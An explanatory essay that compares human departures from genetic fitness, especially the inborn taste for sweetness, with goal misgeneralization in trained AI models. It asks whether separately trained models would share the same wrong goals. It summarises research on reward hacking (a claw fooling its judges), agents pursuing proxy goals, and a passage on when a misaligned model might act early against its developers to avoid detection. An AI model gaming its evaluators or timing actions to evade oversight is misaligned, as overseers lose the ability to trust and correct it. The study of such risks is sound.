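# Human departures from genetic fitness, and whether separately trained AI models would share the same wrong goals

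## What fitness, training and a shared error mean

A departure from genetic fitness is a motive or behaviour that lowers the genetic contribution an organism can expect to make to later generations, compared with something else it could have done. Humans show many of these departures. People sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which has no nutritional value, they have sex with contraception, and some spend decades chasing a kind of status that brings no extra children. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but the human brains it produced often pursue other things. This interests AI researchers because training, the procedure that produces AI models, also favours some behaviours over others, and there is no simple way to tell what a trained model will pursue.

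Nearly everyone likes sweetness, but people differ much more in what else they care about. Some devote their lives to a church and others to racing pigeons. Humans therefore share some departures from genetic fitness and differ widely in others. If developers trained several AI models separately and the models ended up with wrong goals, would they share the same wrong goals or have different ones?

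### Fitness and inclusive fitness

If the birds in a wood differ in some heritable trait, and birds with one version tend to raise more young, that version becomes more common in the next generation without anyone choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* defines this process as "differential reproduction due to differential fitness" among organisms that share an environment. Fitness is an expectation, so a healthy bird that lightning kills before it breeds leaves no young but did not have zero fitness. *Different proxies, different stories*, a study of bighorn sheep, points out that Darwin never gave a measurable definition of fitness. Biologists have since produced many, and most of the modern ones agree that fitness should reflect how well an individual's genes are expected to do in a future population. In that sense, fitness is the expected contribution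 of a heritable trait or genotype to later generations.

An individual's genes also sit in its relatives, and in 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what follows. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own, and discounts those effects by how closely related they are. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours a costly act of help:

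*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is about one half for full siblings and zero for two birds picked at random.

Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, put numbers into the rule. Most nests of this small bird fail, mainly because of predators, and some of the birds that lose a nest late in the season go and feed the chicks at another pair's nest. Helping is hard on them. By the researchers' estimate it cuts a helper's chance of living to the next breeding season from 0.79 to 0.56, a loss of 0.23. A surviving male can expect 0.26 sons that live to breed in a year, and his relatedness to his own brood is 0.48 (a little under half, since other males father a few of the chicks). So *c* = 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48, or 0.0287. On the other side, one helper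 adds about 0.292 surviving sons to the brood it feeds, and its average relatedness to that brood is only 0.16, which gives 0.0467. Help also spares the father some work and improves his own survival, worth another 0.0012. The total is 0.0479, about 67% more than the cost. (The researchers counted only sons because most daughters leave the study area.)

The estimated loss in survival is the least certain of these numbers. Birds that helped did not survive worse than other birds, so Hatchwell and colleagues had to infer the loss by assuming that birds with no relative to help were the same mix of strong and weak as the rest. But the loss would have to be about 0.38, rather than 0.23, to outweigh the benefit of helping.

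Biologists still argue about how general the rule is. Its most abstract, statistical form covers every case of natural selection, even those where *r* is zero, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts that this leaves room for debate about what, if anything, it explains. The simple form assumes that effects add together, but they often don't in real cooperation, according to the commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*. The commentary discusses an alternative that van Veelen (2025) derived in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, a nested family of rules for the different ways one individual's behaviour can affect another's fitness. The simple form seems good enough for the tits, since each extra helper raised the chicks' prospects by roughly the same amount.

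For people, inclusive fitness is mostly a warning against judging fitness only by a person's own children. A childless woman who helps raise her sister's family may have given up less fitness than a count of her own children would suggest.

### Training by loss and reward

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains of the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A training program then shows the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or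 lower the loss, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers call this gradient descent. After billions of nudges, the network usually gives sensible output.

Some tasks have no single right answer to compare the network's output with. Reinforcement learning can be used for these. The network acts, a reward function scores the result, and the program adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of language models commonly use both methods, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the order. They first train a network to predict a huge body of text, which produces a base model, and then turn the base model into an assistant with rewards derived from human judgements of its answers.

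A training run is one complete training of a network from given data, reward and starting weights. Some parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, are chosen at random, and a number called the random seed determines those choices. If a developer changes only the seed, the second network differs from the first only by chance.

### Proxies and the coin

Selection and gradient descent both act on results, and neither acts directly on why an animal or a network did what it did. Organisms and models can therefore come to pursue proxies, which are things that went along with fitness or reward under past conditions but are not the same as either. For example, beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water and ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced, according to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky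 and Soares's book. On an ordinary river, the sound and the leak occur together. A mismatch is a change in the environment that breaks such a link, and silencing a leak is a small example.

The same thing can happen to a network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

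Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for this failure, in which an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that fitted the training conditions but is not the intended one. Their formal test requires that the reward in the new setting be low and that the agent's path τ be more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward than if it is executing an unoptimized routine, or *p*agt(τ) > *p*dev(τ). An agent that blunders into a pit fails the second condition. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often.

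CoinRun shows that training can go wrong even with a correct reward, but sometimes the reward itself is flawed. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rewarded a robot claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked like it was grasping the ball. Every retrained claw would face the same camera and the same easily fooled judges, so a flawed reward is one obvious way for separate training runs to go wrong alike.

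### How the human case entered AI writing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the comparison between evolution and training a standard one. The paper warns that a network that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which it calls a mesa-optimizer, might have a different objective from the one its training rewarded. It uses evolution as an illustration. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out routines that selection has tuned. Humans instead make plans to reach ends of their own, so in novel situations they can do very badly by the standard of inclusive fitness. The paper suggests the decision not to have children as a possible example. A footnote adds that the comparison would not survive "intense scrutiny" and is meant as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

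Yudkowsky and Soares put much more weight on the comparison with evolution. In *You Don't Get What You Train For*, Chapter 4 of their 2025 book, they argue that selection gave people a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for calories as such, and that people with modern technology then made sucralose. The online supplement argues that human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, and that it was far easier for genes to connect a taste to an existing reward system than to build in a concept of healthy food. On this view, training takes similar shortcuts. "Do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" fit the same training data, and a model may learn either. *Selective Breeding as an Alternate Analogy for Gradient Descent*, a reply, holds that training a model for a particular task is closer to dog breeding than to selection in the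 wild.

### The same wrong goal each time

An existence proof can show that a process can yield a wrong goal, but not that it yields the same wrong goal each time. Even if nobody could have predicted a goal, separately trained models could still share it. AI Frontiers gives the peacock's tail as a case of evolution's unpredictability, and the tail would have been very hard to foresee, yet all peacocks have one. In CoinRun, too, the researchers found the same misdirected behaviour across several random seeds.

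Whether separately trained models would share the same wrong goals matters because it could affect when a misaligned model acts. In an online exchange, *Homogeneity vs Heterogeneity in AI Takeoff Scenarios*, Evan Hubinger argued that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, has less reason to act early and risk detection if it expects later models to share its goals. A model that expects a replacement with different goals may lose its only chance by waiting, and a clumsy early attempt would at least warn people.

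A little arithmetic makes the distinction precise. Let each individual *i*, a person or a trained model, miss the target by

*d*ᵢ = *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is the same for everyone and *e*ᵢ belongs to the individual and averages zero across the group. (This *b* has nothing to do with the benefit in Hamilton's rule.) A large *b* makes for a systematic departure, in the same direction across most of the group, while the *e*ᵢ are idiosyncratic departures that differ from one member to the next. Square the misses and average them. The cross term 2*be*ᵢ averages zero and drops out, which leaves *b*² + Var(*e*), where Var(*e*) is the variance, the average of the squared individual parts. The shared fraction is then

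*S* = *b*² / (*b*² + Var(*e*))

If *b* = 3 and Var(*e*) = 4, the average squared miss is 13, of which 9 is common to all, so *S* = 9/13, or about 0.69. If the individual parts are normally distributed, about 93% of the group will miss on the same side.

*S* does not measure how large the misses are. If every miss were a tenth as large, *b* would be 0.3 and Var(*e*) would be 0.04, and *S* would still be 0.69, although the average squared miss would have fallen from 13 to 0.13. A high *S* also doesn't mean that the individuals will get along. Two people who each want to be the richest in town have the same kind of goal, and it makes them rivals. A goal that refers to its holder in this way is called an indexical goal.

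Statisticians call this split the decomposition of error into bias and variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models. Its measure of incoherence, variance divided by total error, has the same form as 1 − *S*. But the classical method measures variance across models retrained with new seeds or data, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured it by giving one fixed model the same question many times. They found that the model's errors became less consistent the longer it reasoned. A model can be consistent in this sense without sharing its errors with other models. If the right answer to a question is A, and one training run always answers B while another always answers C, each is consistent with itself but they don't share an error.

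Either version needs a known target, because errors are measured against it. For that reason, Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with definite answers. On open-ended safety questions, they could report only how widely the answers varied.

The problem is worse with people, because biologists seldom know what would be best for fitness, and whether fitness counts as a target at all is disputed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's favorite amount of sugar in a drink averages 10 grams, with a variance of 4. If 7 grams would be best for fitness, *b* is 3 and *S* is 0.69. If 9 grams would be best, *b* is 1 and *S* is 0.2, though nobody's taste has changed. Twin studies cannot determine the best amount. They estimate heritability, the share of the differences among people in one population that is associated with genetic differences, so they deal only with the *e*ᵢ. If everyone liked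 sugar to exactly the same degree, twin studies would have nothing to measure, however far that liking was from what fitness required.

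## Theory: why a departure spreads through a species while individuals still differ

If nearly every member of a species has the same liking, it probably spread from a few ancestors. Selection spreads a liking because of how it affects reproduction at the time, and the liking can remain after those effects change. So evolutionary theory explains shared departures from fitness fairly easily. It has more trouble explaining why individuals differ, because selection tends to remove differences that affect reproduction.

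### Carrying out what worked before

An animal choosing between two fruits can't tell how many grandchildren each would bring it, but it can taste them. If its ancestors left more descendants when they preferred the sweeter fruit, it will probably prefer sweeter fruit too, and it can act on that preference without any idea of reproduction. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides built much of evolutionary psychology on this point. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they write that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", with its present surroundings as inputs. These programs are adaptations, inherited features that spread because they helped ancestors with some recurring problem. An adaptation only had to work on average, over all the conditions those ancestors met.

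Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) separates the cause of a trait from its consequences. A screwdriver exists because a designer had screws in mind, but the tool itself contains no representation of screws, and a child can use it as a chisel. Taste buds exist because ancestors who liked sugar and fat reproduced, and today the same taste buds lead people to overeat. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

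Robin Dunbar, by contrast, proposed in 1988 that varied social behavior within a species might follow from one underlying rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring reared to maturity. Animals do adjust to their circumstances, often very well, but Tooby and Cosmides reply that an animal can adjust only if it has a mechanism for doing so, and that only past selection could have built that mechanism.

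Tooby and Cosmides use the Israeli kibbutzim as a test case. Unrelated boys and girls grew up there together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides favor the explanation that people inherit a mechanism that treats closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship and dampens attraction. Among foragers, children who grew up so close together were usually relatives, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz, it ruled out suitable partners. The case doesn't show that anyone had fewer children as a result, since other partners were available. But a person calculating how to have the most children would have no reason to avoid an unrelated playmate.

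The kibbutz also shows how a shared rule can produce individual differences. Everyone has the same mechanism, but the people each person avoids depend on which children shared their nursery.

### The Price equation

The theorist George Price published a general formula for this kind of change in 1970. Let *z*ᵢ be the amount of some trait in individual *i*, and *w*ᵢ the number of offspring that individual leaves. Then

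*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) + E(*w*ᵢ Δ*z*ᵢ)

The left side is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next, multiplied by average fitness. The first term on the right is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term accounts for imperfect inheritance. It is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

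The equation can be applied to an example from Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). A breeder has 100 moths, whose color is controlled by one gene, and prefers pale ones. Of these moths, 36 have two copies of the light version, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. Let *z* be the light share of a moth's two copies (1, 0.5 or 0) and *w* its chance of breeding (1, 0.75 or 0.5), which serves as fitness because every breeding moth contributes equally. The average of *z* is 0.6, the average of *w* is 0.8, and the average of their product is 0.54, so the covariance is 0.54 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.06. The second term is zero because a parent is equally likely to pass on either copy. Dividing 0.06 by 0.8 gives a change of 0.075,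 so the light version rises from 60% of the gene pool to 67.5%.

The covariance can also be written as β Var(*z*), where β is the slope of fitness on the trait, or how much fitness rises with each extra unit of the trait. Once everyone has the same version, Var(*z*) is zero and selection can't change the trait, even if β has since turned negative. A species can therefore get stuck with a departure from fitness if a trait spreads while it raises fitness, the alternatives disappear, and the environment then changes. New mutations create alternatives, but complex traits need many of them and change slowly. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that the last 500 human generations count for about a hundredth as much as the last 50,000. Simple traits can change faster, and their example is the ability to digest milk after weaning, which spread among herding peoples.

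### Beetles and bottles

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes an unusually clear mismatch. Male jewel beetles beside a road in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing covers do. The researchers set out four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted beetles within half an hour. The males didn't give up on their own, and ants were attacking one as he tried to mate.

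Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap. Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman explained in *Ecological and Evolutionary Traps* (2002) that a sudden change in the environment can make a once reliable cue lead animals to a bad choice even though a better one is still available. For as long as beetles had lived in Western Australia, a male that flew to big, brown, shiny, bumpy things had generally found a mate. Female beetles were still there when that cue began to mislead males.

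Any male with the ordinary preference is at risk, so the error is systematic. But such a trap need not be permanent, because if some males were choosier and the bottles kept coming, choosiness would covary positively with fitness in Price's equation, and selection would favor it.

### Why complex machinery is shared

The Price equation explains how one trait can spread, but it doesn't rule out a species with several kinds of mind, each with its own machinery. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that sexual reproduction makes such a species very unlikely. An eye or a system for detecting infidelity requires many genes that work together. A child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so if the parents were built from quite different sets, the child would get parts of each design and probably a complete version of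 neither.

Suppose a trait works only when ten independently inherited gene variants are all present. Sperm and eggs are haploid, meaning they have one copy of each gene. If each variant has a frequency of 0.5, about one in 1,000 sperm or eggs (0.5¹⁰) will carry all ten. At a frequency of 0.99, about nine in ten will (0.99¹⁰).

By the same arithmetic, selection acts only weakly on the individual variants while they are uncommon. If the complete set of ten raises the number of offspring by 10%, and the other nine variants each have a frequency of 0.5, only 1 in 512 carriers of the tenth has the complete set. The tenth variant then raises the number of offspring by about 0.02% on average. When the other nine each have a frequency of 0.99, it raises the number by about 9%.

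These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat. People have two copies of most genes. If one copy of each variant were enough, and each variant had a frequency of 0.5, about one person in 18 would have the full set. But the set would usually break up when that person had children.

Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) runs a similar calculation with six genes at 10% each, which gives odds of a million to one against a person having all six. It adds that if gene B works only alongside gene A, then A must become nearly universal before selection can do much for B. A commenter objected that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, provided B does no harm in people without A. This is right, since B's average advantage is only five times smaller than if everyone had A. However, it changes how the genes spread more than it changes the end result. As B spreads, A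 becomes more useful too, and unless something protects the alternatives, both will tend to become universal.

Males and females are only an apparent exception. The species keeps both sets of organs, but the two sexes have nearly the same genes. A man carries most of the instructions for building a uterus, and Tooby and Cosmides explain that a single genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which set of instructions his body follows. Other species use other switches, such as the incubation temperature of the eggs in alligators.

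The argument also explains why a thoroughly inherited trait can have a heritability of about zero. For example, genes determine how many legs people have, and virtually everyone is born with two.

People can share a drive and still differ in its strength, just as everyone has a stomach but stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that all humans have a mechanism for aggression, but that small genetic differences make some people quicker to anger. They compare the effect of genetic differences on the mind to making 10,000 microscopic lesions at random places in each of a set of identical brains. One commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* objected that if all people feel pity but some feel a great deal and others almost none, knowing that the mechanism is universal doesn't help much in predicting what anyone will do. That objection seems fair for predicting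 one person's conduct, but it is less of a problem for predicting which drives will turn up in nearly every population.

### The critics of universality

In *Adaptive Genetic Variation and Human Evolutionary Psychology* (1994), the biologist David Sloan Wilson objected to this argument. He held that selection can maintain useful genetic differences in behavior within a species, and that evolutionary psychologists had dismissed this possibility for humans too quickly. The philosopher David Buller identified the disputed claim as the view that heritable differences are unlikely to involve the presence or absence of complex mechanisms. In *Adapting Minds* (2005), he rejected the idea that there is a single universal human nature.

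Birds called ruffs illustrate the critics' point. Some males defend small territories, others with paler plumage share those territories, and a rare third kind looks like a female and sneaks matings. In 2016, two teams of geneticists traced these differences to a stretch of chromosome, containing roughly a hundred genes, that is reversed in some birds. The reversal largely prevents the two versions from mixing, so the genes are inherited together. Complex inherited types can therefore coexist within one sex, at least where something stops reproduction from shuffling their genes.

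Tooby and Cosmides had allowed for single-gene switches in humans, but thought that switches set by the environment would usually work better, because a gene fixes its carrier's type before the surroundings are known. They knew of no evidence that a hundred functional genes had become linked in this way in humans. They would call personality types alternative strategies only if the traits varied together, the pattern of variation made adaptive sense, and each type did better when it was rare. In 1990 they knew of no human personality trait that met all three conditions. So Wilson and Buller are right that the recombination argument doesn't prove a universal human nature, but it does make separate, many-gene designs for human motivation improbable unless some special arrangement holds them together.

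### What keeps people different

If selection uses up genetic variation, it is surprising how much remains. Twin studies, for example, find heritable differences in what people value. *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller, 2007) compares the main genetic explanations.

One reason individuals still differ is that mutation keeps supplying harmful variants as selection removes them. If copies of a gene mutate to a harmful version at rate *u* per generation, and one such copy reduces its carrier's fitness by a fraction *s*, the harmful version settles at a frequency of about *u*/*s*. With *u* at one in 100,000 and *s* at 1%, one copy in 1,000 is harmful. But a mental ability may depend on very many genes. If it depends on 1,000 like this one, with two copies of each, the average person carries two harmful variants. About one person in seven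 carries none, and a few carry five or more. These differences are idiosyncratic departures from fitness in the strict sense, because each person falls short in a slightly different way. Penke and colleagues thought that this balance between mutation and selection best explained differences in intelligence.

For personality traits such as extraversion, they preferred balancing selection, in which selection itself maintains several variants. This can happen because different conditions favor different variants, or because a variant does better when it is rare. The standard model of the second case has "hawks", which fight over food, and "doves", which retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If the food adds 4 to fitness and an injury subtracts 10, two hawks that meet average (4 − 10)/2, or −3, each, because one wins the food and the other is hurt. A hawk that meets a dove takes all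 4, and two doves get 2 each. If 40% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4, which is 1.2, and a dove averages 0.6 × 2, also 1.2. Doves do better than hawks when hawks are more common than this and worse when they are rarer, so selection keeps both types in the population.

The two types behave very differently, but neither is making a mistake. Some of the variation in what people want may likewise involve no departure from fitness. If so, it shouldn't count toward the individual errors *e*ᵢ.

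Tooby and Cosmides hypothesize that differences in temperament are partly a side effect of selection for chemical variety, which defends people against disease. They argue that parasites adapt to the most common proteins in their hosts, which gives an advantage to hosts with unusual ones. They imagine three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. The occupants live the same way in each, but termites can eat only the wooden one.

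Some genetic variants affect reproduction so little that their frequency drifts by chance. Tooby and Cosmides expect the most diversity where selection has been weakest. People do vary more in their hat color preferences and beliefs about gods than in their desire to keep breathing. But this explains only part of human variation, because people also differ on things that strongly affect fitness, such as how many children to have.

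Individuals can also differ without any genetic difference between them. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata* typically starts life as a female and becomes male when it grows into the largest fish in its group, so Tooby and Cosmides describe the adaptation as the rule for changing sex, rather than either sex. Humans may have many such conditional rules. Suppose everyone has the rule "be aggressive if aggression is likely to work". Muscular people would then be aggressive more often, and if build is heritable, aggressiveness would appear heritable too, even though everyone has the same rule. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability. High heritability of a value or trait therefore doesn't show that people have different genes for the motive behind it.

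Culture then gives the same basic capacities very different content. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* notes that an anthropologist probably wouldn't report that a newly discovered tribe tells stories, but might well record the stories. People learn languages and religions from each other, and these can change far faster than genes. A drive for approval might lead one person to become a monk and another to become a soldier, depending on what earns approval where they live.

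### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala uses his moth example to challenge the comparison between evolution and AI training. He argues that it would be odd to say the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness, because the breeder wanted pale moths and the fitness numbers only measured how strongly he was favoring them. In the wild, the favored traits keep changing. Dark moths had the advantage in industrial England because of soot, and light moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. For example, bushes that grow trunks can shade their neighbors and take over, but the resulting trees shade one another and bear less fruit.

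Sotala argues that selection gave humans many desires, such as to have sex, have children, care for children and make art, and ways of weighing these against one another, rather than a single goal of spreading their genes. People still have those desires. Similarly, developers who trained an AI model on one fixed criterion might expect it to keep the trait they trained. Sotala offers this as weak evidence that alignment could be more robust than the usual comparison with evolution suggests.

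Biologists would accept part of Sotala's argument. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, endorses the view that selection means differential reproduction because of differences in design, which makes traits as central as Sotala wants. But the word "because" also counts against his argument. One commenter pointed out that the breeder chose a color first and fitness followed, while in an English wood dark moths became common because they survived and reproduced better. If every change in the favored color follows a change in what helps moths reproduce, reproduction is a better candidate for the target than any color.

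Another commenter brought up sperm banks. A man can have hundreds of children by donating regularly, with almost no effort, yet hardly any men try. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favored donating to them. That is surely correct, and the same kind of explanation applies to Gwynne and Rentz's beetles, but it doesn't reduce the fitness men forgo by not donating.

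In the discussion, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepted the weaker version, which holds that a drive persists when conditions change, whatever it originally accomplished, so a trained goal may have unintended results in a new setting. He rejected the stronger version, which holds that the behavior will probably become almost unrecognizable, because modern people would still understand an ancient warrior's motives. His main critic thought the weaker version was worrying enough. Old drives can lead to entirely new behavior once people can reason about how to satisfy them, as when curiosity and the fear of death eventually led to the eradication of smallpox.

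A third commenter extended Sotala's point to reinforcement learning. In a basic algorithm called REINFORCE, each update has the form

θ ← θ + α *G* ∇ log π(*a*|*s*)

where θ stands for the network's weights, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability it gives to action *a* in situation *s*, *G* is the reward that followed, and α sets the general size of the steps. The gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely, and *G* multiplies the step. Reward therefore determines how strongly training reinforces an action, much as fitness determines how quickly a trait spreads, and the network need not represent reward at all.

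The commenter cited another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner and failed to get it. The commenter called this a high degree of consistency, since the mouse was doing exactly what training had reinforced. Training in those mazes would have reinforced the same trips to the corner in any other mouse.

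## Experiments and genetics: the taste for sweetness

Biologists understand the human liking for sweetness better than most things people want, because they know which receptor on the tongue detects sweet tastes and have seen newborns smile at them. They can also compare it with the tastes of cats, otters and hummingbirds, whose ancestors lived on very different diets.

### From sugar to reward

People detect sugars with a pair of joined proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, in the membranes of certain taste cells. The outer part of each protein has two lobes, hinged like a clamshell. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, froze purified receptors and imaged them with an electron microscope. The T1R2 clamshell was open at 112 degrees when empty, and closed to about 103 degrees around a molecule of sucralose. As it closed, a loop of T1R2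 pushed against T1R3, and the lower lobes of the two proteins moved apart. Mutations in that loop weakened the receptor's response, so this movement probably switches the receptor on.

The activated receptor frees a signaling protein inside the cell. The cell then releases calcium from its internal stores, lets in sodium and gives off ATP, which excites a nerve, according to the review *Sucralose*. The signal travels through the brainstem and thalamus to the cortex and also engages the brain's reward pathways. No step in this sequence detects which molecule activated the receptor. *The Human Sweet Tooth* reports that when researchers alter an animal's sweet-sensing cells to carry a receptor for a bitter chemical instead, the animal treats that chemical as though it were sweet.

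For most of human history, sweet foods were mainly fruit, honey and milk. The usual explanation for why people like sweetness is that sugar was a quick and safe source of energy, and a taste for it drew growing children to breast milk and fruit (Armitage, Iatridi et al., 2025, *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*).

Sucralose is a sugar molecule with chlorine atoms attached, and people digest hardly any of it. It binds in the pocket that *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* identifies as the binding site for most natural sweeteners. Advantame, a relative of aspartame, is structured quite differently from sugar, but Wang and colleagues found that it closed the clamshell about as much as sucralose did. Cells with the human receptor reached half their full response at 0.9 millionths of a mole of advantame per liter, so the amount needed to sweeten a drink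 supplies no noticeable energy. Both sweeteners taste sweet, though they may not have all of sugar's effects once swallowed.

### Before the first meal

Newborns seem to like sweetness before they have ever been fed, which suggests that people don't learn to like it from eating sweet foods. In *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals*, Steiner (1997) reviews his experiments on infants 3 to 10 hours old who had not yet had any breast milk or formula. Plain water made them do little but swallow. Sugar water made them lick or smack their lips, often with a fleeting smile, and then relax. Bitter quinine made them shut their eyes tightly, gape and turn their heads away.

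Steiner also tested infants born without most of the forebrain, and they made the same faces. He concluded that the brainstem controls these expressions. The result is good evidence that the response is inborn, but it makes the smile weaker evidence of enjoyment, since the smile doesn't seem to require a cortex. Steiner thought "acceptable" might be a better word than "pleasant" for what the sweet face conveyed.

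Observers who know that a baby has just tasted sugar may be more likely to see a smile. To prevent this bias, *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities* (1983) had people score films of 23 newborns without knowing which solution each baby had received. Particular facial features still accompanied particular tastes, and they appeared more often when the solution was stronger. *A method for the assessment of facial hedonic reactions in newborns* repeated the blind scoring with 100 babies, on average 15 hours old, and sugar again brought more expressions of liking than water did. Many of those babies had probably been fed already, so Steiner's babies are the better test of whether the response precedes learning.

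Babies also work harder for sweetness. *A new method for delivering a taste without fluids* (1990) reports that both premature and full-term infants sucked more often and more strongly on gelatin nipples containing sugar, which released the taste with no liquid to swallow. Another team offered glucose and water to eight premature babies who were fed only through a stomach tube. Seven sucked more for the glucose from the first trial, while the eighth behaved completely differently. The seven babies' response to glucose grew with repetition, so experience does have some effect. These experiments exclude learning from meals, but not learning in the womb, where a fetus swallows amniotic fluid.

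### Likers and dislikers

Adults vary a good deal in how much sweetness they like. When researchers give people sugar water of increasing strength, some like it more the sweeter it gets. Others like it more up to a moderate strength and then less, and a third group dislikes it more as it gets sweeter.

Armitage and colleagues used a single strong solution of 20% sugar, roughly twice as sugary as cola. After an overnight fast, 1,435 British and Finnish twins swilled it, spat it out and rated it. Among the Finns, who were about 23 years old on average, 44% were strong likers, 32% were moderate and 24% disliked it. Among the British, who averaged 56, 36% were strong likers, 22% were moderate and 42% disliked it, and their average rating was barely above neutral. The two groups differed in age, sex ratio and country, so the reason the Finns liked the solution more is unclear.

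In one group, 42% of people rated strong sugar water below neutral. But people who dislike it may still have the newborn's response to sweetness. They tolerate sweetness better when it comes with fat, and other studies cited by Armitage and colleagues found that likers and dislikers differ in how much they like sweet products but not in how often they eat them. The experiment in *Learned Liking Versus Inborn Delight* gave adults juice at the sweetness they preferred and at a sweetness they considered undrinkable. At both levels, they felt the tongue movements that sweetness triggers in newborns, but they enjoyed those movements only at the level they called undrinkable. Adults therefore seem to learn a favorite level of sweetness while keeping an inborn reaction that favors more.

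The liking for sweetness is common at birth, but its strength and the level of sweetness at which it peaks come to differ between people. Comparing twins can show how much of that difference is associated with genes. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If only genes made twins alike, and their effects added up, the correlation between identical twins would equal the heritability, and the correlation between fraternal twins would be half that. The British twins came close to this pattern, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.21, and the heritability of liking was 0.48 in the best-fitting model. Among the Finnish twins, it was 0.30. An earlier analysis by Keskitalo and colleagues (2007), which included some of the same British twins, gave an estimate of 0.49. Growing up in the same home had no detectable effect,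 so the rest of the variation, between half and 70%, comes from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement error.

How sweet something tastes is a separate question from how much a person likes it, since two people can agree that a dessert is very sweet when only one of them enjoys it. In *A Common Genetic Influence on Human Intensity Ratings of Sugars and High-Potency Sweeteners*, Hwang and colleagues (2015) had about 1,900 young people, mostly twins, rate the intensity of two sugars and two calorie-free sweeteners. Heritability was about 0.3 for each. A single genetic factor accounted for more than three quarters of the genetic variation across all four, as expected if they all act through one receptor. Some of the differences between people may start in the receptor itself, since *TAS1R2/TAS1R3 Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms Affect Sweet Taste Receptor Activation by Sweeteners*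 reports that variants of its genes change how it responds.

Like all twin results, these figures concern only differences between people. The newborn experiments are better evidence of where the average liking for sweetness came from.

### Bad for health, or bad for fitness?

British sugar rationing gives a rough idea of how much sugar people eat when nothing stops them. From July 1942, the government allowed each person about 8 ounces of sugar a week and 12 ounces of sweets a month, or roughly 44 grams a day if the sweets were pure sugar. Adults averaged 41 grams a day in early 1953, close to that limit, and about 80 grams soon after sugar rationing ended that September, according to figures from Gracner and colleagues (2024) cited in *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*.

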